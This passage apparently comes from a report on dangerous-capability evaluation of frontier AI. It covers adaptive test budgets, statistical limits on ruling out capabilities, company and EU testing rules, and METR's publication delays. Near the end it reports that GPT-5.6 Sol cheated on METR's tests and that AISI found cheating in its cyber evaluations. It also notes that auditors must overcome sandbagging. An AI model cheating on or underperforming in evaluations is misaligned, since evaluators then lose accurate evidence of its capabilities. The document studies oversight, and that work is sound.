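The best method at the smallest budget used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible failure rates for each scenario. For each trial, it draws a rate at random from each scenario's range, multiplies it by the points for a failure, and runs the scenario with the highest product. It then updates that scenario's range based on the outcome.

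The basic version treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely for an untried scenario, so the chance of drawing a rate above one half is 50%. After five trials with no failure, that chance falls to 1 in 64, so the method moves away from scenarios that seem safe but still tries them occasionally. The comparison multiplies each draw by the number of points a failure is worth. A scenario that has failed once in two trials has an average draw of 50%, so it averages 2.5 points if a failure is worth five. A scenario that has failed in both of its trials averages only 0.75 points if a failure is worth one.

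The full version also uses what the researchers know about a scenario before running it, such as whether it involves a payment. After each trial, a statistical model uses all the results so far to predict the failure rate of every scenario, including untried ones. The prediction carries the weight of two real trials, so real results soon outweigh it.

The table shows each method's points as a percentage of the most anyone could have collected by knowing every result beforehand.

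| Method | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal trials for every scenario | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Mostly run the highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Mostly run the highest failure rate × points | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Basic Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Thompson sampling with scenario information | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

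With 50 trials, about 6% of the total, the full version collected 3.5 times as many points as equal allocation. It found about twice as many failures (roughly 44 compared with 22), and those failures were worth more on average. It used only 2.8% of its trials on scenarios that never failed, compared with 34.2% for equal allocation.

The simple rule of multiplying the observed failure rate by the points achieved most of the gain, reaching 82.1%, four percentage points below Thompson sampling. Scenario information clearly improved on the basic version only at 50 and 100 trials. Thompson sampling did much better than the simple rule at 300 and 500 trials, probably because it explores less as the evidence builds up, while the simple rule keeps choosing at random one time in ten. An evaluator with little time to build software could start with the simple rule.

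These results may not carry over to dangerous-capability testing. About 43% of the airline trials failed, so the methods had many failures to learn from. The equivalent event in a dangerous-capability test is the model succeeding at a harmful task, which may be much rarer. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, 50 trials will produce no successes about 60% of the time. An adaptive method would then have little information except the evaluator's own severity ratings.

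The points system also rewards repetition, since a scenario that fails ten times earns points ten times. With 50 trials for 70 scenarios, at least 20 got no trial. Maji and Chowdhury acknowledge that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones. For dangerous capabilities, one genuine success is usually enough to show that a model can do a task, so an evaluator would do better to count each task once and then test others.

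Adaptive testing can also take longer, because each choice depends on earlier results. Fifty eight-hour runs take almost 17 days one after another, but eight hours if they all run at once. Five batches of ten would take 40 hours and still let evaluators change the plan four times. For METR, fewer runs would save money and reviewing time but little calendar time, since the runs are only a small part of its process.

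### Ranking models with fewer tests

An evaluator with many models may want to know which are most capable before fully evaluating any of them. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in machine translation, where people score each translation by hand. It replays 37 evaluation campaigns from 2023 to 2025, which averaged 15 models and 570 texts each and had about 290,000 human scores in total.

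The usual method scores every model on the same number of texts. One alternative, rank sampling, starts with five texts for each model, then chooses a model for each further text with probability proportional to one divided by its current rank. The second-placed model is therefore half as likely as the leader to get each further text. With 15 models and a stable ranking, the leader would get about 30% of the further texts and the last model about 2%, compared with 6.7% each under equal allocation.

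The researchers scored each method on how well its results matched the ranking from the full data, giving more weight to the top places. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. Averaged over different budgets, equal allocation scored 0.924 and rank sampling 0.951. Dropping the weakest model at each stage scored 0.949, and testing whichever model's next score would most reduce uncertainty about the ranking scored 0.950.

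The benefit of rank sampling is therefore a more accurate order at the top for the same amount of work. When every place counted equally, it did slightly worse than equal allocation, at 0.885 compared with 0.892. Zouhar and colleagues advise evaluators to decide first which places matter. They also found that when the texts ran from easy to hard and they simply averaged the scores, rank sampling fell to 0.849, because models with fewer scores had been tested only on the easier texts. Correcting for difficulty raised it to 0.903.

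*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on dangerous capabilities. The experiment includes WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a bioweapon. It adapts a method from school examinations, in which a computer chooses each question based on the student's earlier answers.

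The method gives each model a level θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the question separates models above and below that difficulty. The researchers scored a harmless response as a success, which on WMDP-Bio means a wrong answer. The chance of a harmless response is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The information from a question is a² × P × (1 − P). For a given discrimination a, it is highest when P is 50%. At 95% it is less than a fifth as high, because the evaluator could have guessed the result. After each answer, the computer updates its estimate of θ and picks the question with the most information at the new estimate.

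On WMDP-Bio, 78 adaptively chosen questions, about 6% of the total, gave a rank agreement of 0.90 with the full test. Choosing 78 questions at random gave 0.86, so most of the saving was possible without adaptive selection. Adaptive selection helped much more on AIR-Bench, a test of responses to harmful requests, where six adaptively chosen questions gave 0.91 and six random ones gave 0.73. On SafetyBench, another of the six benchmarks, random selection reached 0.90 with fewer questions than adaptive selection.

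Spagliardi and colleagues measured the 0.90 agreement on groups of ten models. In a group that size, a test that swapped first place with second, third with fourth, and so on down the list would still have an agreement of 0.94. A test could therefore reach 0.90 and still be wrong about which model knows the most.

The method also needs results from earlier models to estimate how difficult each question is and how well it separates stronger models from weaker ones. These estimates may not hold for a much more capable new model. Each question requires only a single answer, whereas the most worrying cyber and AI research abilities involve many steps.

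Multi-step tests are harder to shorten. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that they often have only dozens or hundreds of tasks, and that a shorter version has to work with new scaffolds as well as new models. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) reports a modest saving on coding tests, where information about the agent and the tasks gave a first estimate of ability about as accurate as testing the agent on ten random tasks. This could save a useful amount of money if each task is expensive, but an agent's score on old coding tasks may be weak evidence about a new danger.

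Even a perfect ranking of 20 models doesn't show whether the top model has crossed a capability threshold, because all 20 could be below it or above it. To find out which models have crossed the threshold, an evaluator should put more runs into those whose results are close to it. The evaluator can stop testing a model that is clearly above it, even if that model ranks first.

### How many failed runs rule out a capability

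Suppose a model attempts a harmful task six times and fails every time. If its true success rate were 39%, it would still have about a 5% chance of failing all six. At 95% confidence, the evaluator can therefore say only that the success rate is no higher than 39%. After n runs without a success, the upper limit is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 failures, the limit falls to about 5%, which may still be too high if an attacker can try many times. The table shows the limit for different numbers of runs, and the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in ten attempts if the true rate were at the limit.

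| Runs without a success | Upper limit on success rate | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 99% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 64% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 10% |

These extra runs can be expensive. In the earlier example of a 128-hour task, each run costs at least $25,600, so 60 runs would cost at least $1.5 million, most of METR's 2024 target for a whole evaluation.

Running many tasks a few times each does not fully solve the problem. If a model fails all six attempts at each of ten tasks, those 60 failures mean its average success rate across the tasks is probably below 5%. But its success rate on any one task could be much higher, and an attacker may need only that task. Similarly, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor GPT-6 Astra solved any of Irregular's Elite challenges, which is more reassuring if there were many challenges and each model tried them many times.

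An easier task can provide stronger evidence for the same money. Suppose an evaluator knows from other models that hints make success at least five times as likely. If a new model fails all 29 runs with hints, its success rate with hints is below 10% at 95% confidence, so its rate without them should be below 2%. Showing this without hints would take about 150 runs, all of them failures. The calculation fails if hints help the new model less than they helped the others.

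All these limits apply only to the conditions of the test, including its scaffold. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly added that an absence of observed failures in its tests of the model's behavior does not establish reliability across settings.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

An evaluator may want to check the results during an evaluation and stop early. Ordinary statistical tests assume that the number of runs is fixed beforehand, and each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks, a nominal 5% chance of a false alarm becomes about 14%.

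*Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (Holmes and Walker, 2026) proposes a way to stop a test early without raising the error rate above the evaluator's chosen limit. At each step, the evaluator calculates the chance that an ordinary test would give a significant result at its planned length, assuming there is no real effect from then on. If that chance is high enough, the evaluator can stop.

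*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) treats testing as a series of bets. An evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against a claim about the model, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. If the claim is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, so an evaluator who does reach it can reject the claim at 95% confidence, no matter how often they have checked the results.

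For example, suppose the claim is that a model succeeds at a harmful task at most 10% of the time. The evaluator could use a bet that multiplies its money by 5 after each success and by about 0.56 after each failure. If the first two runs both succeed, $1 becomes $25, which is enough to reject the claim and stop testing.

Showing that the success rate is below 10% takes much longer. The evaluator now bets against the claim that the rate is at least 10%. The most aggressive bet multiplies the evaluator's money by 1.11 after each failure and loses all of it after a success. Even with this bet, the evaluator needs 29 failures in a row to reach $20, the same number as in the table. Stopping early can therefore save a lot of work when a model is clearly dangerous, but much less when the evaluator is trying to show that it is safe.

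The auditing paper also separates two claims that an evaluator might want to reject. One is that the AI system performs at or above a set level on every type of case. The other is that the auditor has a search method that will find a type of case where performance falls below that level. The researchers test both claims at once and sometimes reach a conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

Rejecting the claim about the auditor shows that this auditor's search doesn't work, either because the system is safe or because the search is poor. The researchers prove that passing the audit certifies the whole system only if the auditor is powerful enough, and only as the number of observations grows very large. To be powerful enough for a dangerous capability, an auditor would need to elicit it at least as well as an attacker could and have a way to overcome sandbagging.

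## Written rules on when a model must be tested and when testing can wait

Evaluators rarely decide alone when an evaluation begins. Developers set many of the dates in written policies, which also list the dangerous capabilities they look for and the safeguards they will add at each capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each wrote such a policy voluntarily. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

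The company policies now also have some legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers even models they use only internally, and a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, it remains unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that serves as its official framework under the California act and its public summary under the EU Code. It partly overlaps with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework.

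### Triggers based on effective compute

The companies' first policies required a new test when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) had grown by a set multiple. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an example. If a developer uses three times as much computing power as a year earlier, and its methods have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown ninefold. At twice that rate of progress, it would grow 81-fold in a year, as much as it would otherwise grow in two.

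The table applies both growth rates to the companies' original triggers. The rates are illustrative, and neither is a measurement of real progress.

| First policy | Growth that made a test due | Time at ninefold growth a year | Time at 81-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
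| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A trigger of this kind prompts tests more often when models improve faster, so nobody has to revise the policy to keep up. But it mostly misses improvements made after the main training run, when better fine-tuning, prompts or tools can make a model more capable with very little computing power. Anthropic and Google DeepMind therefore added a three-month time limit to cover these improvements.

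Anthropic combined its fourfold trigger with a sixfold buffer. A model was supposed to pass only if its effective compute could grow sixfold before it reached a capability threshold. The next test came due after fourfold growth, leaving room for another 1.5-fold growth before the threshold. If training continued and effective compute grew ninefold a year, evaluators would have about two months for the next round of tests. At 81-fold growth a year, they would have about one month.

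The company soon missed this schedule. In its public record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit and says the extra time improved elicitation. Some of its evaluations still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

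In October 2024 Anthropic extended the time limit from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. It had found that the shorter limit made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. If time were the only trigger, the change would cut full assessments from four a year to two, and a team of the same size could spend twice as long on each. But a model that had improved through fine-tuning might go three months longer before its next assessment.

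Anthropic also removed the sixfold buffer itself and a rule that elicitation should use 1% of computing power. It replaced them with a requirement to match the effort an attacker might make and to estimate informally how much further work would improve the model. The company did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to say precisely how large the buffer should be. The safe-wait calculation for postponing a test depends on the buffer's size, so this uncertainty is a serious obstacle to using the calculation.

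### What Anthropic's Risk Reports replaced

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the old assessment schedule with regular Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months. Each report covers all the models the company has released, and some that it uses only internally, as they stood on a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

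The earlier policy required comprehensive testing when a particular model had changed enough. A Risk Report is due even if nothing has changed, but Anthropic does not have to publish one with each new model. For each model in the report, Anthropic must describe its capability tests and safeguards, judge the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It can analyse similar models together if it explains why it grouped them. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has dozens of pages on Mythos 5 and a model it calls "Model 2", and about a page on the company's other models.

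If Anthropic releases a model the day after a Risk Report's coverage date, the report it publishes 30 days later will not include that model, and the next report may take another six months. The model could therefore be in use for about seven months before a Risk Report covers it. It would still have a system card, the document of test results that Anthropic publishes when it releases a model.

Off-cycle updates are meant to cover the most important cases in between. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or from automated research. The policy sets no numerical threshold for "significantly". It also sets no deadline for the determination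 that starts the 30 days, so a shortage of evaluators could delay that determination without Anthropic breaking the rule.

A calendar limit also responds less to fast progress than the old trigger did. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow ninefold in the six months allowed between reports, more than twice the increase that used to trigger an assessment. Anthropic could avoid this by reporting every three months or publishing an off-cycle update, but it would have to choose to.

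Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide whether its evidence is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must also approve it if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose similar risks. The policy names nobody who can grant an extension. The Responsible Scaling Officer can settle questions of interpretation, and the board can change the policy after consulting the Trust. Anthropic updated the policy four times between February and July 2026.

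Version 3.0 also changed what a late test can delay. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, but kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. Outside those situations, a late evaluation no longer gives the safety team an automatic reason to stop a training run.

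### Event-based rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires tests when certain events occur and sets no maximum interval between tests. OpenAI must test every new frontier model it plans to release, and any AI agent that is a substantial advance, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. It must also retest an existing model if a significant change in how people can use it, such as publishing its weights, leaves the earlier reports out of date.

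Minor updates and smaller models derived from larger ones need the full process only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. OpenAI can therefore defer the full process for these models, but it still has to run some test to notice an unexpected rise. It expected to release models more often and concluded that it would need evaluations that scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, notes that these evaluations need few resources and that OpenAI would run its rigorous "Deep Dives" less often. How well the deferral rule works therefore depends on how sensitive the scalable evaluations are.

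The level of capability also affects when a model must be tested. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, High for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical for models that could open new ones. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. A test just before release would come too late to show that safeguards were needed during development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's coming model Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and describes new work on monitoring and containment at every stage of training.

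OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide whether to accept them. Those leaders therefore judge whether an update is small enough not to need a full evaluation.

Google DeepMind's first framework aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Later versions dropped both numbers, and the company now relies on its early warning evaluations. Outsiders can therefore no longer work out when the next test of a Google model is due.

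### Testing duties in the EU Code

The Code requires two levels of testing. Under Measure 1.2, developers run lighter-touch evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. They choose the trigger points for these, which can be based on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, the number of people with access, the computing power used while the model runs, or the tools it can use. If the results are worrying, developers must test more widely or in more depth, up to a full risk assessment.

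The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market, and another if it has reason to believe that its original case for release no longer holds, for example after giving the model new tools or learning of a serious incident. Developers must also update the assessment of their most capable models at least every six months. They don't have to repeat earlier work that is still valid.

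The tests in a full assessment must meet Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3. Measure 3.2 requires methods that are at least state of the art, including some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. Appendix 3 sets standards for scientific rigour and requires enough elicitation to match what a realistic attacker could manage, as well as qualified staff with enough computing power and time. A lighter-touch evaluation does not have to meet Appendix 3, so developers can run one much more often.

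A developer can skip the six-month update if neither the model nor its use has materially changed, or if the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month. The second exception is sensible because it keeps evaluators from spending the last few weeks before a release on a model that is about to be replaced. But it relies on the new model being released on time, so if the release is delayed by three months, the old model stays in use with an overdue assessment.

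Developers can also rely on a comparison with a "safe reference model". To count as "similarly safe or safer", the new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. The developer also must not foresee any new way for the new model to cause severe harm, or know of a difference in its design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The comparison applies to each risk separately, so a model could qualify for biology and still need full testing for cyber.

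A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk. Other models do, unless the developer can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. With another 20 working days for the evaluation, a developer starting its search from nothing could need eight weeks to get any outside results, not counting negotiation or security checks. Keeping a list of approved evaluators would save most of the first four weeks.

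Under the Code, no official grants extra time for testing. Developers can submit the finished report slightly late if they provide an interim version first, but they must still finish the assessment before release.

The table compares the four sets of rules. OpenAI's row is based on the April 2025 version.

| Rules | What makes testing or analysis due | Longest interval | Who judges the evidence |
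|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The reporting date, or a significantly more capable model | Six months between Risk Reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a major advance in an agent, or a significant change in use | No fixed limit | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | Regular early warning evaluations | No fixed limit | Company governance bodies |
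| EU Code | The developer's own trigger points, release, or a weakened case for safety | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

### Using an earlier model as a reference

The EU Code's comparison is a form of relative capability assessment, which developers were already using. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) explains the method. The Forum is an industry body, and its report draws mainly on its members' practice, so the report is better evidence of what developers do than of whether the method is safe.

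An evaluator compares the new model with one that has already been evaluated. If the new model is generally less capable than a model that was safe without safeguards, the evaluator can conclude that it is safe without them too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same ones. This comparison is usually enough for a model that is well behind the frontier.

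If the comparison is inconclusive, the evaluator moves on to a bottleneck assessment, which tests for a particular skill that an attacker would need to cause serious harm. In biology, experts might think that beginners fail mainly because they lack laboratory skills, so the evaluator would test whether the model can supply those. If the model removes every bottleneck that the experts can identify, the evaluator may simulate a large part of an attack, with and without the model's help. The Forum adds that developers don't always follow this order and sometimes run an uplift trial early to check whether they have identified the right bottleneck.

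The comparison needs benchmarks that correlate with the dangerous ability and still separate strong models from weaker ones. Evaluators also need to use the same prompts for both models and check that neither has seen the questions in training. If the new model refuses more questions, it may score lower without being less capable, so evaluators have to separate refusals from wrong answers.

Even a careful comparison can miss a narrow improvement. A model might match its predecessor on general biology but be much better at one laboratory technique. The Forum suggests asking experts in the field to look for such cases, which takes some of the expert time that the comparison was supposed to save.

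Any mistake in the original evaluation also carries over to the comparison. If poor elicitation hid half of the reference model's ability, a new model with the same measured score may be equally dangerous, and neither will have been adequately tested. Better agent software creates a similar problem because it can improve both models equally, bringing them closer to the threshold without changing the gap between them.

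### How small steps add up

Suppose an evaluator skips the full evaluation whenever a new model is no more than 10% more capable than the previous release. After eight such releases, the newest model could be more than twice as capable as the last one that was fully evaluated, even though every release followed the rule.

If ability grows by a factor of r at each release, it has grown by a factor of rⁿ after n releases. It uses up a buffer of B after ln(B)/ln(r) releases, rounded up to a whole number.

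| Increase at each release | Releases until ability has doubled | Releases until it has grown fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 29 |
| 10% | 8 | 15 |
| 20% | 4 | 8 |
| 40% | 3 | 5 |

If a developer released an update every month, each 10% more capable than the last, it would use up a fourfold buffer in 15 months. If each update were compared with a fixed reference model, the second would be 21% more capable than it and would need a full evaluation.

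Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and successive models score 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. If the scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference between two models is about 14 points. An evaluator who compares each model only with the previous one could therefore report no significant change at every step, even though the last model scores 20 points higher than the first. Giving both models the same questions would reduce the error, but small gains could still add up unnoticed if each new model became the reference for the next.

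The wording of a policy can allow or prevent a long chain of models that nobody has assessed. The EU Code prevents it by requiring that the reference model, against which a new model is compared, has either been through a full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. However, developers can disregard minor increases in capability that do not appreciably raise the risk, and these could still build up if each assessed model became the next reference.

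Under Anthropic's off-cycle rule, a new model is compared with every model whose risks the company has publicly analysed. A model without such an analysis isn't added to the comparison, which is a useful protection. But an analysis in a system card is enough, and Anthropic publishes system cards with its releases. If each card contains even a short analysis, every release is added to the comparison. The main safeguard against many small steps adding up is then the next Risk Report, which is due within six months however small the steps have been.

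Anthropic has also used a fixed reference. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Fifteen small improvements would eventually trigger that promise, but might not if each model were compared only with its predecessor. An evaluator could get much the same protection by requiring a new full evaluation once the total change since the last one exceeds a limit, and could add a time limit in case the benchmarks miss something.

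METR had a clear reference point for its decision on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it had already assessed GPT-5. The same reasoning would not have justified comparing the next model only with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### The American testing window and new audit laws

In June 2026 the US government adopted a voluntary approach in Executive Order 14409. Developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release, under a confidential framework, but they can also offer less time or none. The 30-day maximum is about 21 working days, which is close to what the EU Code treats as suitable for most evaluations.

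Within 30 days, evaluators could complete a time-horizon evaluation and perhaps some expert-led tests, but not a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues. A government that wants evidence from such a trial before a release would have to use a trial of an earlier model and argue that the new model is similar enough for the results to apply.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted the order to go further. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he called for mandatory tests for risks involving cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

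Even a mandatory test can depend on the evaluator's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require evaluation by the American government's AI testing institute. The testing institute could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have released its model if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have had force only if the testing institute had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

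In the earlier example of a team that receives three requests a month and can complete two, a 30-day deadline would stop the backlog from growing, because developers would release one model in three without a finished test. The official queue would stay short, so the shortage of testing capacity would be easy to overlook unless the government published how many evaluations expired.

State laws add other work, such as the audits in Illinois' SB 315. An auditor mainly checks whether a developer did what it promised, rather than testing what a model can do, but an audit may take up the same specialists' time. If two specialists spent three weeks answering an auditor's questions, the audit would use six staff-weeks, as much as test B or C in the earlier planning example. Anthropic has already committed to an outside review of its compliance with its own procedures about once a year.

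Auditors also need a rule they can check. They can easily tell whether a company published two reports more than six months apart, but if the company promised only to test "regularly", they would have to decide for themselves what that meant.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed federal legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could save the time that outside teams now spend arranging access for each release, but a specialist embedded at one company is unavailable to test another company's models.

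### Vague intervals and the case for flexibility

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* is the most detailed criticism of these policies. Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, scored 12 company frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores are not only due to comparing a young industry with much older ones.

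The researchers object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which most companies use for important decisions like pausing development. The text often doesn't specify who has the final say. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. If nobody in particular has to decide whether to postpone a test, a postponement may go unrecorded.

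The study covers companies' written policies and predates Anthropic's move to Risk Reports. A company may test far more often than its policy requires, so the scores are weak evidence of how much testing takes place. They are better evidence of how little an outsider can predict or verify. The researchers conclude that the frameworks are more useful for improving a company's own practice than for holding it to account.

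Developers have some evidence for their side. Anthropic tried a three-month limit and found that it led to rushed work. It also found that detailed methods went out of date as research progressed, and that the most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that benchmarks become too easy and evaluators have to replace them. A policy that named a benchmark in 2024 might by now require a test that every new model passes.

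This is a good argument for leaving the choice of tests to evaluators, but a weaker one against a maximum interval, since a company can promise a full assessment every six months without saying which tests it will use. Anthropic kept a limit of six months. The evidence that three months was too short also comes from one company's account of one late round, and a larger team might have met the three-month limit.

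A developer could keep some flexibility and still make delays visible. For example, it could set a six-month limit, let a named executive extend it once by 30 days, and publish the reason within a week. Under such a rule, Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024 would have been a routine extension. Outsiders could count the extensions, and a company that extended every deadline would probably need more evaluators or a different interval.

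Even a flexible rule can be hard to write. Anthropic acknowledges that its threshold for automated AI research has been difficult to put into practice. By Anthropic's definition, the threshold is met if AI systems could replace its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July, when it decided that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

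On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. A rule that relied only on tests of current models would not have led Anthropic to act at that point, so in this case its discretion may have led it to give the warning earlier.

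It may still have come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If METR is right and this is the same threshold, the detection lag was almost four months, well within the six months that Anthropic's policy allows between Risk Reports.

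## Which models evaluators tested, skipped or received late

Most of the written rules apply to developers. METR and the government institutes choose which models to test from those they can access. They publish only part of this work, but the published part gives some idea of which models they chose, which they left out and how long the results took to appear.

### METR's priorities and coverage

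METR prioritizes the risks of autonomous AI. On its time-horizon page, it warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable models.

Measuring time horizons also competes with METR's other projects for time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) sets out plans to assess the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, study autonomous capabilities and automated AI research, and measure how well automated monitors work. These plans don't include biological weapons, so a model that was unusually good at biology but ordinary at software would be a low priority for METR.

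From March 2025 to May 2026, METR added 20 named models and some from the Qwen family to the page. Of the 20, eight were from OpenAI, six from Anthropic, two each from Google and DeepSeek, one each from xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and none from Meta. METR doesn't give a reason for each choice, but the distribution may reflect which companies had the most capable models or which ones gave METR access.

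On 2 September 2026, METR's time-horizon page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't have one either, although METR had tested it in June. METR's policy is to publish an estimate once the model is public and METR is confident in the figure. A missing estimate could therefore mean that METR never tested the model, hadn't finished testing it, or didn't trust the result.

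GPT-5.6 Sol belongs in the last group because METR (2026) found that it cheated. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, according to a July 2026 post on its blog. More capacity would help evaluators check suspicious runs, but they still might not get a figure they were willing to publish.

### How long the public waited for METR's results

The table compares each model's release date with the date METR added the model's time horizon. For GPT-5.5, the table gives only a minimum wait, so it doesn't list an exact release date. AISI had published an evaluation of the model by 5 May, and METR still had no result for it on 2 September.

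| Model | Release date | Date METR added a result | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 19 November 2025 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 |
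| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 36 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to a limited group | 8 May 2026 | 31 |
| GPT-5.5 | By 5 May 2026 | None by 2 September 2026 | At least 120 |

The average wait for the nine models with results was 34 days. Including GPT-5.5 at its minimum wait raises the average to 43 days. An average that leaves out the missing cases understates the delay, as in Bova, Di Stefano and Han's mathematical model.

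A wait of several weeks can make a result out of date. METR published GPT-5.2's time horizon one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. If frontier models' time horizons double every four months, they grow by about 9% in 15 days and 55% in 77 days. A late result still helps METR estimate the long-term trend, but it can't inform the decision to release the tested model.

METR's results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 may have come late partly because METR was improving its test. It announced an expanded set of tasks at the end of January 2026 and added both models to its results within a week. It also listed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for a second time on 3 February, presumably because it had measured the model again on the new tasks.

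The average wait was 66 days for Google's two models, 27 for the four OpenAI models that had results and 24 for Anthropic's three. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the difference could come from access, technical problems or METR's priorities.

### Why a publication date is not a test date

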